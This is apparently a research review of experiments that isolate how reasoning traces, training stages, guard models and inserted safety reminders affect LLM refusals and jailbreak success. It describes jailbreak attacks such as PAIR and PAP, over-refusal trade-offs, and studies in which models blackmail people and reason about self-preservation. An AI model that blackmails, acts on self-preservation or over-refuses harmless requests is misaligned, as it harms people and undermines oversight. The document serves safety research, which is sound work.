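The contributions in each row add up to 5.60, as do the averages. The leave-one-out losses add up to only 4.35 because the steps partly overlap. The audit has the smallest leave-one-out loss, at 0.94, less than half that of the safety step, though its average contribution is almost as large as the others'. Its leave-one-out loss is small because it repeats rules that the other two steps have already applied.

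The choice of score also changes the result. On the safety score alone, the same calculation attributes 2.93 of the 6.40 points gained to the safety step, 1.90 to the helpfulness step and 1.57 to the audit. The safety step loses its lead on the combined score because, used alone, it makes answers slightly less helpful. With 1,500 prompts, each safety score has a standard error of a little over one point, so two versions a point apart may not differ, but the total gain is much too large to be chance.

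The steps are added "in every order" only in the calculation; when the system runs, their sequence stays the same. Zhang and colleagues also changed the sequence itself, which revealed an effect that removing parts alone would have missed. Running the safety step before the helpfulness step made little difference (62.49), but running the audit first gave 60.61 or 60.81, depending on what followed, which is worse than leaving the audit out.

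### Extra text as a placebo

Each Align3 step also makes the model write more, so the gain might come from additional reasoning of any kind. A control for this, like a placebo in a drug trial, is extra reasoning text of about the same length that lacks the component being tested.

Zhang and colleagues' comparison of Align3 with a method called MoreThink is close to an ablation. MoreThink keeps the model thinking by inserting a word such as "Wait" whenever it is about to stop. On Qwen3-14B, MoreThink used an average of 1,837 tokens, against 1,832 for Align3, but its safety score of 70.07% was practically the same as with ordinary thinking. Length therefore explains almost none of Align3's gain on that model. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, MoreThink raised safety by 2.0 points, so extra thinking might explain some of Align3's 5.0-point gain there, although Align3 used fewer tokens than MoreThink.

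The helpfulness step contains no safety rules, yet it raised Qwen3-14B's safety score by 2.3 points when used alone. This could be chance, or any reminder of the rules may prompt the model to refer again to the full set, which every version received with the question. MoreThink controls for length but not for reminders. To test the reminder explanation, researchers would need a placebo that repeats irrelevant rules at the same points in the trace.

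### Rewards that work only together

CRAFT, a training method for reasoning models, shows the opposite pattern from Align3. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Reasoning Alignment*, wanted to stop models from writing harmful reasoning and then giving a safe refusal. The method begins with a contrastive step, which arranges the model's internal representations so that safe and unsafe traces lie far apart. Reinforcement learning follows, with three rewards:

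- The hidden-state reward is high when the model's internal state at the end of the trace lies near those of safe traces.
- The answer reward is high when an automatic evaluator rates the final answer as safe.
- The consistency reward is high when the safety estimated from the internal state matches the evaluator's rating of the answer, whether both are high or both are low.

The researchers retrained Qwen3-4B-Thinking without each part in turn. To score each version, they averaged the harmfulness of its reasoning traces and answers on two sets of harmful prompts, one of which includes jailbreaks. Scores here run from 0 to 100, and lower is safer.

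| Version | Score | Rise above full CRAFT |
|---|---|---|
| Full CRAFT | 9.9 | – |
| Without the answer reward | 27.9 | 18.0 |
| Without the hidden-state reward | 35.3 | 25.4 |
| Without the consistency reward | 37.1 | 27.2 |
| Without the contrastive step | 42.3 | 32.4 |
| Original model | 52.4 | 42.5 |

The rises that Luo and colleagues report as percentages are actually percentage points. Without the consistency reward, the score is 27.2 percentage points higher. That is 3.7 times as high, an increase of 275%.

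The losses from removing each of the three rewards add up to 70.6 points, far more than the 42.5 points that the whole method gains, so they can't be separate contributions. The version without the contrastive step shows that the hidden-state and consistency rewards overlap. Neither can be calculated without that step, so this version trains on the answer reward alone and scores 42.3. Adding the hidden-state reward raises the score by 5.2 points, adding the consistency reward instead raises it by 7.0, and adding both raises it by 32.4.

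The reward definitions suggest why the consistency reward does little without the hidden-state reward. A model can earn the full consistency reward when its internal state and its answer are equally unsafe, and it can earn the hidden-state reward while its answer remains harmful. To earn both, it needs a safe internal state and a safe answer. This would also explain why removing the answer reward does the least damage, since the other two already favour safe answers indirectly. A developer who saw only the leave-one-out figures might drop the answer reward as the weakest part, or wrongly describe the consistency reward as the main cause of the gain.

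The results varied little between three training runs, so chance is a smaller concern than the choice of evaluator. The same evaluator provides the answer reward in training and scores final answers in the test, which could favour any version trained on that reward. The ablation also doesn't measure over-refusal. Luo and colleagues found that training on safety data alone made models refuse too much, and they added harmless prompts to counter this, so some of the differences between versions may come from how readily they refuse.

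### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The obvious parts of deliberative alignment to separate are its two training stages. OpenAI describes supervised fine-tuning as giving the model "a strong prior for safe reasoning", which reinforcement learning then teaches it to use more effectively. To test that account, researchers can compare four versions of the model: one with no safety training, one with safety data only in fine-tuning, one with it only in reinforcement learning, and one with both. If OpenAI is right, reinforcement learning alone should work less well than the full method, because a model that seldom consults the rules produces few good reasoning traces for the grader to reward. This ablation can show how much each stage contributes, but not whether writing a trace matters when the model runs, because all four versions write one.

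Experiments with open models give some idea of what reinforcement learning adds. *Beyond SFT* (2025) found that reinforcement learning improved safety across a wide range of risks, and did so more consistently than fine-tuning on safety traces. Depending on the dataset, fine-tuning could also lower accuracy in mathematics and science.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) give more detailed figures in *Reasoned Safety Alignment*. Their models write a short summary of their intended answer, even when the request is harmful, then check it against safety policies before answering or refusing. The summary is meant to reveal harm that a jailbreak has disguised in the request. The researchers tested versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmful requests presented plainly and under seven kinds of jailbreak. One of these jailbreaks, PAIR, used an attacking model to write new prompts for each version.

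| Version | Safe responses, average (%) | Safe responses under PAIR (%) | Harmless jailbreak-like prompts answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50.1 | 26.2 | 99.2 |
| Fine-tuned without the written check | 71.7 | 32.9 | 96.4 |
| Fine-tuned with the written check | 90.5 | 69.7 | 99.2 |
| Written check, reinforcement learning | 99.3 | 96.8 | 96.0 |

The two fine-tuned versions differ in more than the check. The version without the check learned from 262,000 examples in the public WildJailbreak dataset, while the version with it learned from 80,000 examples that also included attacks made with PAIR. The researchers therefore trained another version that had the check, using 63,000 examples from WildJailbreak alone. It still outperformed the version without the check, so familiarity with the attacks is unlikely to explain the result. However, the two versions' examples were still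 filtered differently.

Reinforcement learning further improved safety. It also reduced wrongful refusals of ordinary harmless prompts that sound risky, but it increased refusals of harmless prompts written to look like jailbreaks, from 0.8% to 4.0% for the Llama model and from 1.6% to 11.2% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, supplied the safety reward in training and also scored the results in the table. Relying on it alone would be a serious weakness, but two other automatic judges produced the same ranking.

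### What STAR-1's examples contribute

The STAR-1 researchers kept only the best 1,000 of their 41,000 training examples and ran experiments meant to show why so few were enough. They fine-tuned two small reasoning models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on different sets of examples and averaged the share of safe responses over four benchmarks.

- Models trained on STAR-1 gave safe responses 91.8% of the time.
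- Models trained on 1,000 STAR-1 candidates that had received lower quality ratings reached 80.0%.
- Models trained on 1,000 random examples from SafeChain, an earlier set of safety traces that don't cite policies, reached 66.6%.
- Models trained on all 40,000 SafeChain examples reached 71.0%.

The first comparison is a reasonable test of the quality filter, which seems to add about 12 points. The paper also attributes the 25-point gap between STAR-1 and the small SafeChain sample to STAR-1's policy-based reasoning, but the evidence for this is much weaker because the two datasets contain different requests from different sources, and only one went through STAR-1's filter. Isolating the effect of the policies would have required generating traces for the same 1,000 requests with and without the policy text and filtering both sets in the same way.

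More data seems unlikely to have closed the gap, since forty times as many SafeChain examples helped by only four points. Cao and colleagues similarly found that training on 500 of their examples gave an average safety score of 89%, against 94% for the full 80,000. They trained for 15 passes over the small sets and two over the full one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data size, but training on the 500 examples still involved far fewer examples in total, counting repeats.

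STAR-1's 1,000 requests are all harmful, and models trained on them refused an average of 31.1% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. When the researchers added up to 915 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, with suitable traces, the refusal rate fell to 21.9%, but the share of safe responses also fell, from 94.0% to 90.3%. Without the over-refusal test, removing the harmless examples would have looked like an improvement with no downside.

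The most informative experiment deletes the reasoning from the training examples and leaves the requests and answers in place.

| Model | Before training (% safe) | Trained with traces | Trained on answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reasoning models* | | | |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 35.8 | 90.3 | 54.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 45.4 | 93.3 | 79.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 55.7 | 94.6 | 89.5 |
| *Ordinary chat models* | | | |
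| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 81.6 | 94.1 | 94.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 80.7 | 93.8 | 97.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85.0 | 91.4 | 97.7 |

For the reasoning models, removing the traces lowered scores by 18.5 points on average, with the drop ranging from 36.2 points in the smallest model to 5.1 in the largest. For the ordinary chat models, training on answers alone worked better in every case. How much written safety reasoning helps in training therefore depends heavily on the model. The researchers suggest that the traces disrupt what chat models have already learned about safety. It may also be easier to train a model on examples in the format it already uses.

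The models trained on answer-only examples saw the same number of requests but far less text, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of safety reasoning. A placebo would replace the safety traces with equally long traces without detailed safety reasoning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes research in which simple reasoning in the training data gave comparable safety, which suggests that elaborate deliberation may be unnecessary. The table also omits over-refusal rates, so some of the near-perfect scores may belong to models that refuse almost anything suspicious. The next section covers the results of Ri and colleagues' later tests of STAR-1 and other defences.

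### Students trained on traces, under an adaptive attack

Pathmanathan and Huang used PAIR to attack models trained on a larger reasoning model's safety traces, allowing the attacker up to eight rounds of revision. With this training, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 88% to 68% for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and from 68% to 18% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

These reductions are large, and they are more persuasive than the same figures on a fixed list of prompts because the attacker adapts. But they aren't evidence that the reasoning was responsible, because the trained students had more safety examples as well as traces, and the experiment can't separate the two. Pathmanathan and Huang label the comparison group "instruction tuning", but it consists of the students as their developers released them, with no extra training on the 41,000 safety prompts. A better comparison would be a student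 trained on the same requests and refusals with the traces deleted. In STAR-1's experiment, that kind of training worked at least as well as training with traces for ordinary chat models like these students, although that experiment didn't include an adaptive attacker.

The same study examined why trained students still fail. Inside the network, their unsafe responses were closer to the model as it was before training. Pathmanathan and Huang therefore sampled eight responses to each prompt and selected the one least similar to that earlier model. Across their combinations of teacher and student, this cut the ASR by 28% to 35% on three benchmarks, relative to taking a single response. Choosing one of the eight at random changed the ASR by less than 3%, which shows that the gain comes from the selection rule and not from sampling more.

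The method still worked after reinforcement learning, so that stage had not removed the old behaviour. The method did almost nothing for models that had gone through ordinary instruction tuning without learning to reason. Pathmanathan and Huang conclude that the problem may be a by-product of teaching reasoning to a model that lacked it. The evidence fits that conclusion, but the link to the old model is only a correlation so far. Selection also lowered scores on mathematics and general knowledge by 8% and 11%. It barely helped under PAIR, where Llama's ASR fell from 68% to 66% and Qwen's stayed at 18%.

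### Guard models, and cases in place of rules

A developer can easily ablate a whole guard model by disconnecting it, which leaves the main model unchanged. Cao and colleagues report results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with and without Llama Guard screening its output. On average, the model gave safe responses 50.1% of the time alone and 78.1% with the guard, but the guard's effect varied widely by attack. Against GPTFuzzer, which mutates known jailbreak templates, the guard raised the rate from 13.7% to 99.7%. Against PAP, which wraps requests in persuasive language, it raised the rate only from 64.9% to 71.6%. The guard caused almost no extra refusals of harmless prompts.

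Llama Guard gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning. GuardReasoner, another guard model, reasons first. On the two attacks for which Cao and colleagues report both, the guard that reasons did no better:

| Guard | Safe under PAIR prompts made for GPT-4o-mini (%) | Safe under PAP (%) | Harmless XSTest prompts answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1 | 64.9 | 93.6 |
| Llama Guard | 46.3 | 71.6 | 93.6 |
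| GuardReasoner | 45.7 | 67.7 | 93.2 |

This comparison is poor evidence against reasoning in guards. The two guards are separate models with different training, and one of them, Llama Guard, was also the judge, so it was likely to agree with its own verdicts. A proper ablation would compare one guard's verdicts with and without a written explanation, or train two copies of a guard on the same labels but include explanations for only one. It would also need a separate model as the judge.

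Researchers can also replace a part instead of removing it. In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare detailed safety rules with worked cases that show how to apply rules in particular situations, much as court precedents show how to apply a statute. They argue that rules alone work poorly for open models when the right answer depends on context. They use reinforcement learning to train a model on its own case-based reasoning, and report that this reduced both harmful answers and over-refusal. As with removal, the comparison must be fair. Researchers can attribute the improvement to the cases only if the rules-only model receives the same reinforcement learning, and the two sets of instructions should be similar in length.

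### Training benefit and run-time benefit

Reasoning traces can improve a model's safety both during training and at run time. During training, they may teach the model what the rules are and which requests violate them, and the model may then apply this knowledge even if it never writes another trace. At run time, writing a trace may help the model work out how to handle the request in front of it. If all the benefit comes from training, the system can skip the trace and answer faster without becoming less safe.

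Separating the two takes four tests, each of which measures the ASR with the same attacks:

| | Run without a trace | Run with a trace |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained without safety traces** | A | B |
| **Trained with safety traces** | C | D |

Both groups learn from the same requests and final answers, so A − C is the benefit of training on traces when the model doesn't write one. C − D is the further benefit of writing one. Their sum, A − D, is the total benefit. B shows how a trace affects a model that never learned safety reasoning from examples.

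Comparing only A (neither training nor trace) with D (both) doesn't show how much the training and the trace each contribute. Suppose the attack success rate (ASR) is 40% in A and 10% in D, a reduction of 30 points. If the ASR is 15% in C (training only), the training accounts for 25 of those points, and the developer could drop the trace and lose only 5. If the ASR is instead 38% in both B (trace only) and C, neither the training nor the trace does much alone, and dropping either would lose 28 of the 30 points.

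None of the experiments in this section fills all four cells. STAR-1's trace deletion compares D with a model trained on answers only. That model belongs in A if it has learned to skip its trace and in B if it still writes one, but we can't tell which from the safety scores alone. Pathmanathan and Huang compare D with a model that lacks the extra safety examples, so their baseline falls outside the table. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-14B with thinking on and off, which measures the effect of a trace without any added safety training, as in A and B. The trace raised the model's safety score by 5.7 points.

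Cao and colleagues argue that run-time methods aren't enough without safety training. Their evidence compares their own trained models with other companies' models, which differ in many other ways. Some of their results count against the claim. An instruction to put safety before helpfulness raised GPT-4.1's average share of safe responses on two attacks from 43% to 79%, and the model refused hardly any more harmless prompts. The same approach raised DeepSeek V3's share of safe responses from 35% to 80%, but the share of harmless prompts it answered fell from 93% to 81%.

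The full design has a practical problem in B and C, where a model has to run in a way it wasn't trained to. A model trained always to write a trace may behave strangely when forced to answer at once, and some of the resulting failures would come from the unfamiliar format rather than the loss of deliberation. Training on a mixture of traces and direct answers helps. When Cao and colleagues added 1,000 ordinary examples with direct answers, the model skipped its safety check on normal questions and remained about as safe on harmful ones. The request still determines which mode such a model uses, so researchers would have to override this to compare the modes on harmful prompts.

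The experiment takes little compute, at least for small models. Fine-tuning an eight-billion-parameter model on STAR-1 took 45 minutes on eight workstation graphics cards, and the answer-only version has less text to process. Two such runs and four rounds of testing would fill the table.

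## Cutting, resampling and adding reasoning text

Researchers can also intervene in the reasoning trace. They can cut it short and have the model answer from what remains, compare the answers it gives before and after a particular sentence, or insert a sentence, such as a reminder to consider safety. If the trace determines whether the model refuses, at least some of these changes should alter the answer.

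In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) cut, resampled and added reasoning text in four open reasoning models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. They concluded that whether these models refuse or comply is largely determined before they write any reasoning, and that the reasoning mostly rationalises the choice.

Their 2,500 harmful prompts consist of 2,000 jailbreak-style requests from the WildJailbreak dataset and 500 from FORTRESS, an expert-written set about weapons, terrorism and other serious crime. The 2,885 harmless prompts come from three sets that test for needless refusals. The researchers left out standard sets such as AdvBench because the better-protected models rarely fail on them. Four guard models labelled each final answer as refusal or compliance without using the trace.

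### Predicting the answer from the first token

A language model represents each token internally as a long list of numbers. Ri and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict from the list for the first token of the trace whether the model would end up refusing. They scored the probe by AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher refusal score to a randomly chosen refusal than to a randomly chosen compliance. AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

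The AUROC was 0.84 to 0.95 when measured separately on harmful and harmless prompts, and 0.90 to 0.97 on a mixture of the two. The separate scores are more informative because a probe could do well on the mixture just by recognising harmful requests. A classifier that saw only the first word of the trace did little better than chance, so the word itself is a poor predictor of the outcome. Probes placed along the user's prompt predicted the outcome poorly until near its end, which suggests that the information forms as the model finishes processing the request.

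An outcome can be predictable from the first token without being fixed at that point. The first token may encode how suspicious a request looks, while the trace turns that signal into a refusal. The experiment also doesn't compare the probe with a classifier that uses the prompt's text, so some of the probe's success may come from simple features of the prompts. For example, GPT-OSS-20B complied with 45% of the FORTRESS prompts and 23% of those from WildJailbreak, so a probe could beat chance on the harmful prompts just by telling the two datasets apart.

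Ri and colleagues accept that early prediction is not necessarily a fault, since some requests are clear enough to decide at once. They had to alter the trace to find out whether it can still change the outcome.

### Cutting the trace short

For each prompt, the researchers sampled eight traces and cut each one after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. They then sampled eight final answers from each cut trace. If *q* is the share of those eight answers that refuse, their measure is

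continuation variance = average of 4*q*(1 − *q*) over the eight traces

A cut trace scores 0 if all eight answers agree and 1 if they split four to four. If seven of the eight refuse, it scores 4 × 7/8 × 1/8 = 0.44.

A model that decided each answer by tossing a fair coin would average 0.875, not 1, because eight tosses usually don't split evenly. The average of *q* is then 1/2. The average of *q*² is the square of that, 1/4, plus the variance of *q*, which is the variance of a single toss (1/4) divided by eight, or 1/32. Therefore

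average of *q*(1 − *q*) = 1/2 − (1/4 + 1/32) = 7/32

and four times 7/32 is 0.875.

All four models scored below 0.2 when the researchers kept only 20% of the trace, and the scores fell further as they kept more. Ri and colleagues call these scores near zero, which slightly understates them, though they are far below the coin-toss figure. An average of 0.2 could mean that 46% of the cut traces produced one answer in eight that differed from the rest, or that a fifth of them split evenly.

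The larger problem is that continuation variance measures whether answers from the same point agree, not whether the answer changes as the trace goes on. Suppose a model's reasoning favours refusal for the first half of its trace, then identifies the request as harmless and switches to helping. If the model is forced to answer eight times at each point, it refuses every time at 20% of the trace and helps every time at 80%. The continuation variance is zero at both points, although the reasoning reversed the decision. Ri and colleagues describe such cuts as forcing the model to answer, so the rest of its reasoning is never generated. To support their claim that outcomes rarely change after the first 20%, they would need to compare the refusal rates at 20% and 100% of the same trace.

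For most of the models, keeping more of the reasoning trace tended to increase compliance with both harmful and harmless requests, while GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both. Forcing the models to continue reasoning past the point where they would normally stop made little further difference.

The researchers also compared each model with thinking on and off. They sampled 32 answers per prompt in each mode and labeled the prompt by the majority. Depending on the model and the prompt set, 70% to 97% of prompts had the same label in both modes. Thinking did not improve both rates in any model. With thinking on, Qwen3, Olmo and Phi-4 answered both kinds of prompt more often, and GPT-OSS answered them less often. Counting smaller shifts gave similar results, with Phi-4 a mild exception.

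These results are better evidence that thinking fails to improve the models' judgement than that it has no effect. The trace changes the majority answer on up to 30% of prompts, so it is more than a rationalisation of an answer already chosen, although some of those changes may come from the unfamiliar format.

### Easy prompts and confident mistakes

A model can answer an easy prompt without deliberating, so stable answers might only show that most of the prompts were easy. Ri and colleagues cite two studies of ordinary reasoning questions that give this objection some support. In both, the final answer was often readable from the first tokens on easy questions, but much less so on hard ones.

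The objection that these prompts were easy doesn't justify the models' errors. Qwen3-8B complied with 86.9% of the harmful prompts, and its low continuation variance means that it usually did so consistently. The prompts were easy only in that the model seldom departed from the wrong answer, and deliberation should have helped with them. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) reports that models similarly failed to correct themselves. In the four models it tested, most traces contained no harmful material, but when a trace did become harmful, the final answer tended to become more harmful too.

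A better test would focus on prompts that a model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers, because averages over thousands of prompts can hide deliberation that helps on a few difficult ones.

### Changes of stance within a trace

Traces often look deliberative because they argue one way and then the other. To test whether this affects the answer, Ri and colleagues sampled four traces for each of 500 prompts, half of them harmful. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled every sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance, or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of traces, depending on the model, switched at least once between the two leanings.

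For each switch, the researchers cut the trace before and after the change of stance and sampled 100 final answers from each point. They then calculated

effect of the switch = *s* × (refusal rate after − refusal rate before)

where *s* is +1 for a turn towards refusal and −1 for a turn towards compliance. If the refusal rate rises from 40% to 70% after a turn towards refusal, the effect is +0.30. A positive value means that the answers moved in the same direction as the text.

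Visible deliberation seldom changed the decision. Between 71% and 92% of the switches had no statistically significant effect. About three-quarters came when at least 95% of the answers sampled before the switch already agreed. Of the switches that did have a significant effect, 87% to 98% moved the answers in the direction of the text.

The first figure probably overstates how often the text has no effect on the answer. All three labelling models agreed on only 64% of the sentences in a check, and a switch that exists only because of a labelling error can't affect the answer. The test can also miss small effects. With 100 answers on each side, a refusal rate near 50% must change by about 14 percentage points to be significant at the usual 5% level.

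Small effects can add up over a long reasoning trace. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer. They selected traces in which the model followed the hint without mentioning it, then pasted longer and longer portions of these traces into the same questions with the hint removed. The model gave the wrong answer more often as they pasted more of the trace, and the increase was usually gradual. Testing one sentence at a time would have missed much of the trace's influence.

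Neither problem fully explains why so many switches occur when the outcome is already nearly certain. The same pattern appears outside safety. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that when reasoning models reflect on an answer, they mostly confirm it. Including these reflections in training data was useful, but generating them at run time improved results only marginally.

### Inserting safety reminders

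If models don't deliberate usefully on their own, a developer could try to prompt them to do so midway through a response. Three methods do this.

The simplest method is SafePath (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), which starts the reasoning trace with the sentence "Let's think about safety first". One version trains the model to write this sentence when it receives a harmful prompt. The other inserts it at run time and needs no training. On R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the inserted sentence cut the harmfulness score on StrongREJECT from 37.3 to 9.8 out of 100. A similar reminder at the end of the trace resulted in a score 18 points higher than one at the start.

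But preventing the model from reasoning at all cut the score to 0.4, so removing the trace improved safety more than guiding it did. The reminder, however, preserved the model's other abilities. With it, the model solved 53% of competition mathematics problems, compared with 40% without reasoning. Jeung and colleagues' benchmarks did not include an over-refusal test, so their results don't show how many harmless requests either method blocked.

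Progressive Self-Reflection (PSR), described in *Think Twice, Generate Once* (Phan, Li and Lei, 2025), stops the model every 32 tokens and has it judge whether the text so far is harmful. If it judges the text harmful, PSR returns to the last safe point and the model writes a new continuation. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 77.5% to 5.9%. That model doesn't write a separate reasoning trace, so the checks applied to the answer itself.

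SafeRemind inserts a question about whether the request could cause harm at points of low entropy, where the model's next word is unusually predictable. Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026) observed in *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* that self-questioning sentences tended to follow such points. These sentences were common in traces that led to safe answers and almost absent from the others.

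On R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, SafeRemind raised the share of safe responses on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, from 53% to 90%. It also raised refusals of XSTest's harmless prompts from 4.4% to 19.2%. Kim and colleagues describe the inserted question as triggering self-correction, but one of their own ablations suggests a simpler explanation. They tried inserting the reminder every time, at a fixed place:

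| Where the reminder goes | Safe responses on JailbreakBench (%) | Harmless XSTest prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 53.0 | 4.4 |
| In the prompt | 86.0 | 29.2 |
| In the trace, every time | 100.0 | 31.6 |
| In the answer | 99.0 | 23.6 |
| In the trace, at low entropy (SafeRemind) | 90.0 | 19.2 |

A reminder placed in the answer, after the reasoning trace, was almost as effective as one placed in the trace and caused fewer needless refusals. Much of the benefit may therefore come from pushing the answer towards refusal rather than from better reasoning.

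### Nine defences tested again

Ri and colleagues tested these three methods and six training methods, including STAR-1 and STAIR, on their own four models. No defence improved both the ASR and the over-refusal rate on any model. The table shows three cases where fewer attacks succeeded but needless refusals increased. RAPO, the one training method in the table, rewards a model for matching the amount of safety reasoning to the risk. Safety calibration is calculated from the other two columns.

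| Model and defence | ASR (%) | Over-refusal (%) | Safety calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, SafePath | 86.9 → 68.2 | 6.0 → 13.5 | 0.07 → 0.18 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning, SafeRemind | 47.3 → 33.3 | 38.5 → 70.4 | 0.14 → −0.04 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think, RAPO | 70.6 → 17.7 | 21.2 → 49.9 | 0.08 → 0.32 |

With SafeRemind, Phi-4 refused harmless prompts slightly more often than harmful ones. This can happen because WildJailbreak disguises harmful requests, while the harmless sets contain requests that sound dangerous.

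The researchers conclude that the defences move models along a trade-off without improving it. The Phi-4 result fits this, but the other two are more favourable. RAPO prevented 53 successful attacks per 100 harmful prompts but caused 29 more refusals per 100 harmless ones. Higher calibration doesn't prove better judgement, though, because a model that answers almost everything starts with a score near zero and can raise it just by becoming stricter.

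Defences can also weaken a model that is already fairly safe. Training GPT-OSS-20B on STAR-1 raised its attack success rate from 26.5% to 71.7% and lowered over-refusal from 44.9% to 14.8%. The STAR-1 examples apparently undid some of OpenAI's safety training.

The results for inserted reminders apply to adapted versions of the original methods. PSR checked only the reasoning trace, at most four times per prompt, and had no effect on Qwen3-8B's ASR. Four checks at 32-token intervals cover only a small part of a typical trace and none of the answer, where the original PSR made its checks. The adapted SafeRemind used a different rule for detecting low entropy and inserted up to three reminders, whereas Kim and colleagues preferred one. In their own test on XSTest, refusals of harmful prompts rose from 33.5% to 64.5% and refusals of harmless ones from 4.4% to 19.2%, so calibration rose from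 0.29 to 0.45. Reminders increased over-refusal in both studies, but the studies tested no models in common, and their estimates of the benefit differ.

Ri and colleagues also found that traces with inserted reminders usually contained fewer changes of stance. On Olmo, the number fell by more than 60% with each of the three methods. They interpret this as a loss of deliberation. The reminder could also have helped the model settle the question sooner, and counting changes of stance can't distinguish between the two explanations.

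ThinkSafe and STAIR, which train a model on its own traces, reduced the number of switches but left the outcome as predictable from the first token as before. STAR-1 and SafeKey, which use traces from other sources, reduced the probe's AUROC by 0.11 on average and left the number of switches that affected the answer largely unchanged. Training can therefore weaken the early signal without making the later reasoning more influential.

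### Text that the model would not have written

A reminder inserted by a researcher is usually an off-policy edit, meaning the model would have been unlikely to write it at that point. An on-policy edit uses text the model could plausibly have produced. To make one, researchers sample many continuations from the same point and select one with the meaning they want.

Macar and colleagues compared the two kinds of edit in scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or expose private information. They inserted sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested alternatives. Sentences that were handwritten, taken from other models or taken from the same model in another context had almost no effect on the model's decision. Sentences resampled from the model at the point of insertion had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behaviour.

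An inserted reminder that fails is therefore weak evidence that the model's own safety reasoning would fail too. SafePath lowered GPT-OSS-20B's attack success rate only from 26.5% to 22.5%, perhaps because the inserted sentence didn't fit the model's reasoning and so had little effect on it. This can't explain the results on Olmo and Phi-4, where the reminders clearly changed the answers, mostly by making refusals of every kind more common. Cutting a trace short raises a related problem, because the model wrote the remaining text but might never have stopped there.

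During resampling, a model often replaces a deleted sentence with another that means the same thing. *Thought Anchors* (2025) therefore counts only replacements with a different meaning. The deleted idea may still return later in the trace, so Macar and colleagues resample repeatedly until it stays out. In the blackmail scenarios, statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them hardly affected the decision. Sentences that planned the blackmail were harder to remove, and removing them affected the decision more.

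The same method could be used to study refusals. Researchers could delete the sentence in which a model first states that a request breaks its rules, let the model continue reasoning, and compare only the traces in which it never makes that point again. If the model refused just as often, that would be good evidence that it didn't need to write the point down in order to refuse.

### How well models recover from edited traces

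An edit may also fail because the model corrects for it. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) edited the traces of nine open reasoning models on problems in mathematics, science and logic. They used seven kinds of edit at five points in each trace. The edits were harmless (such as a paraphrase), noisy (such as a passage from Wikipedia) or misleading (such as a false mathematical fact). After each edit, the model generated eight continuations.

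Most models solved nearly every problem in at least five of eight attempts, whatever the edit. Early edits did more damage than late ones, and the smallest model recovered least well. Recovery often began with an expression of doubt, such as "Wait", and could make the trace much longer.

Paraphrasing caused the most consistent drop in accuracy, although it preserved the content. Rewriting the trace removed many of its expressions of doubt, and the models then continued in the same confident style. Paraphrasing only the first tenth left most traces about 60% shorter. Replacing a model's reasoning with a tidier version may therefore change the model's behaviour even if every argument stays the same.

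These results need two qualifications when applied to safety. Every model had already solved the problems used, so each was able to reach a correct answer. Recovery is desirable when the inserted text is false, but the same tendency could lead a model to return to a harmful answer after a sensible reminder. Von Recum and colleagues did not test harmful requests, so this remains a conjecture.

A different worry is that a model might notice the edit, realise it is in an experiment and change its behaviour. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, edited half of the traces they gave to four large open models and asked them which traces had been changed. Even when warned that edits were possible, the models did only slightly better than chance, and the difference was often not significant. Without the warning, they performed at chance.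 They often failed to notice that the second half of a trace was missing, or that another model had written the whole trace.

Those models therefore seem unlikely to be deliberately adjusting to the experiment. But a foreign sentence can influence a model less than the model's own words do, even if the model doesn't recognise it as foreign, so off-policy edits remain a concern.

Researchers outside the companies can't easily repeat these experiments on the strongest proprietary models, whose interfaces don't let users supply part of the trace. Ri and colleagues name the moderate size of their models as a limitation. They examined the larger Qwen3-32B only to see whether its internal states separated refusals from compliance. The states did so at the first token, as in the smaller models. Ri and colleagues also list measuring only refusal and compliance as a limitation. Their results don't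 cover deception, privacy or conversations in which a harmful request emerges over several turns.

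## Varying how long a model thinks under attack

Researchers can also leave the content of the trace alone and vary the reasoning budget, which is how much text or computation a model may use before it answers. They run the same attacks on the same model at several budgets and measure the attack success rate (ASR). Testing several budgets is more informative than comparing thinking on and off, because a steady fall in ASR as the budget grows is harder to attribute to an unfamiliar format, and the shape of the curve shows where more thinking stops helping.

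Researchers commonly set the thinking budget in one of two ways. Many commercial models have an effort setting, such as low, medium or high, which leaves the exact length to the model. With open models, researchers can use budget forcing, in which software either ends the trace at a fixed number of tokens and makes the model answer or, as in MoreThink, makes the model continue when it would otherwise stop.

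### The first results, on o1

Work on this question began with an OpenAI study from January 2025, *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied how much reasoning they requested from o1-preview and o1-mini and how much effort the attacker put in. They did not train the models against the attacks.

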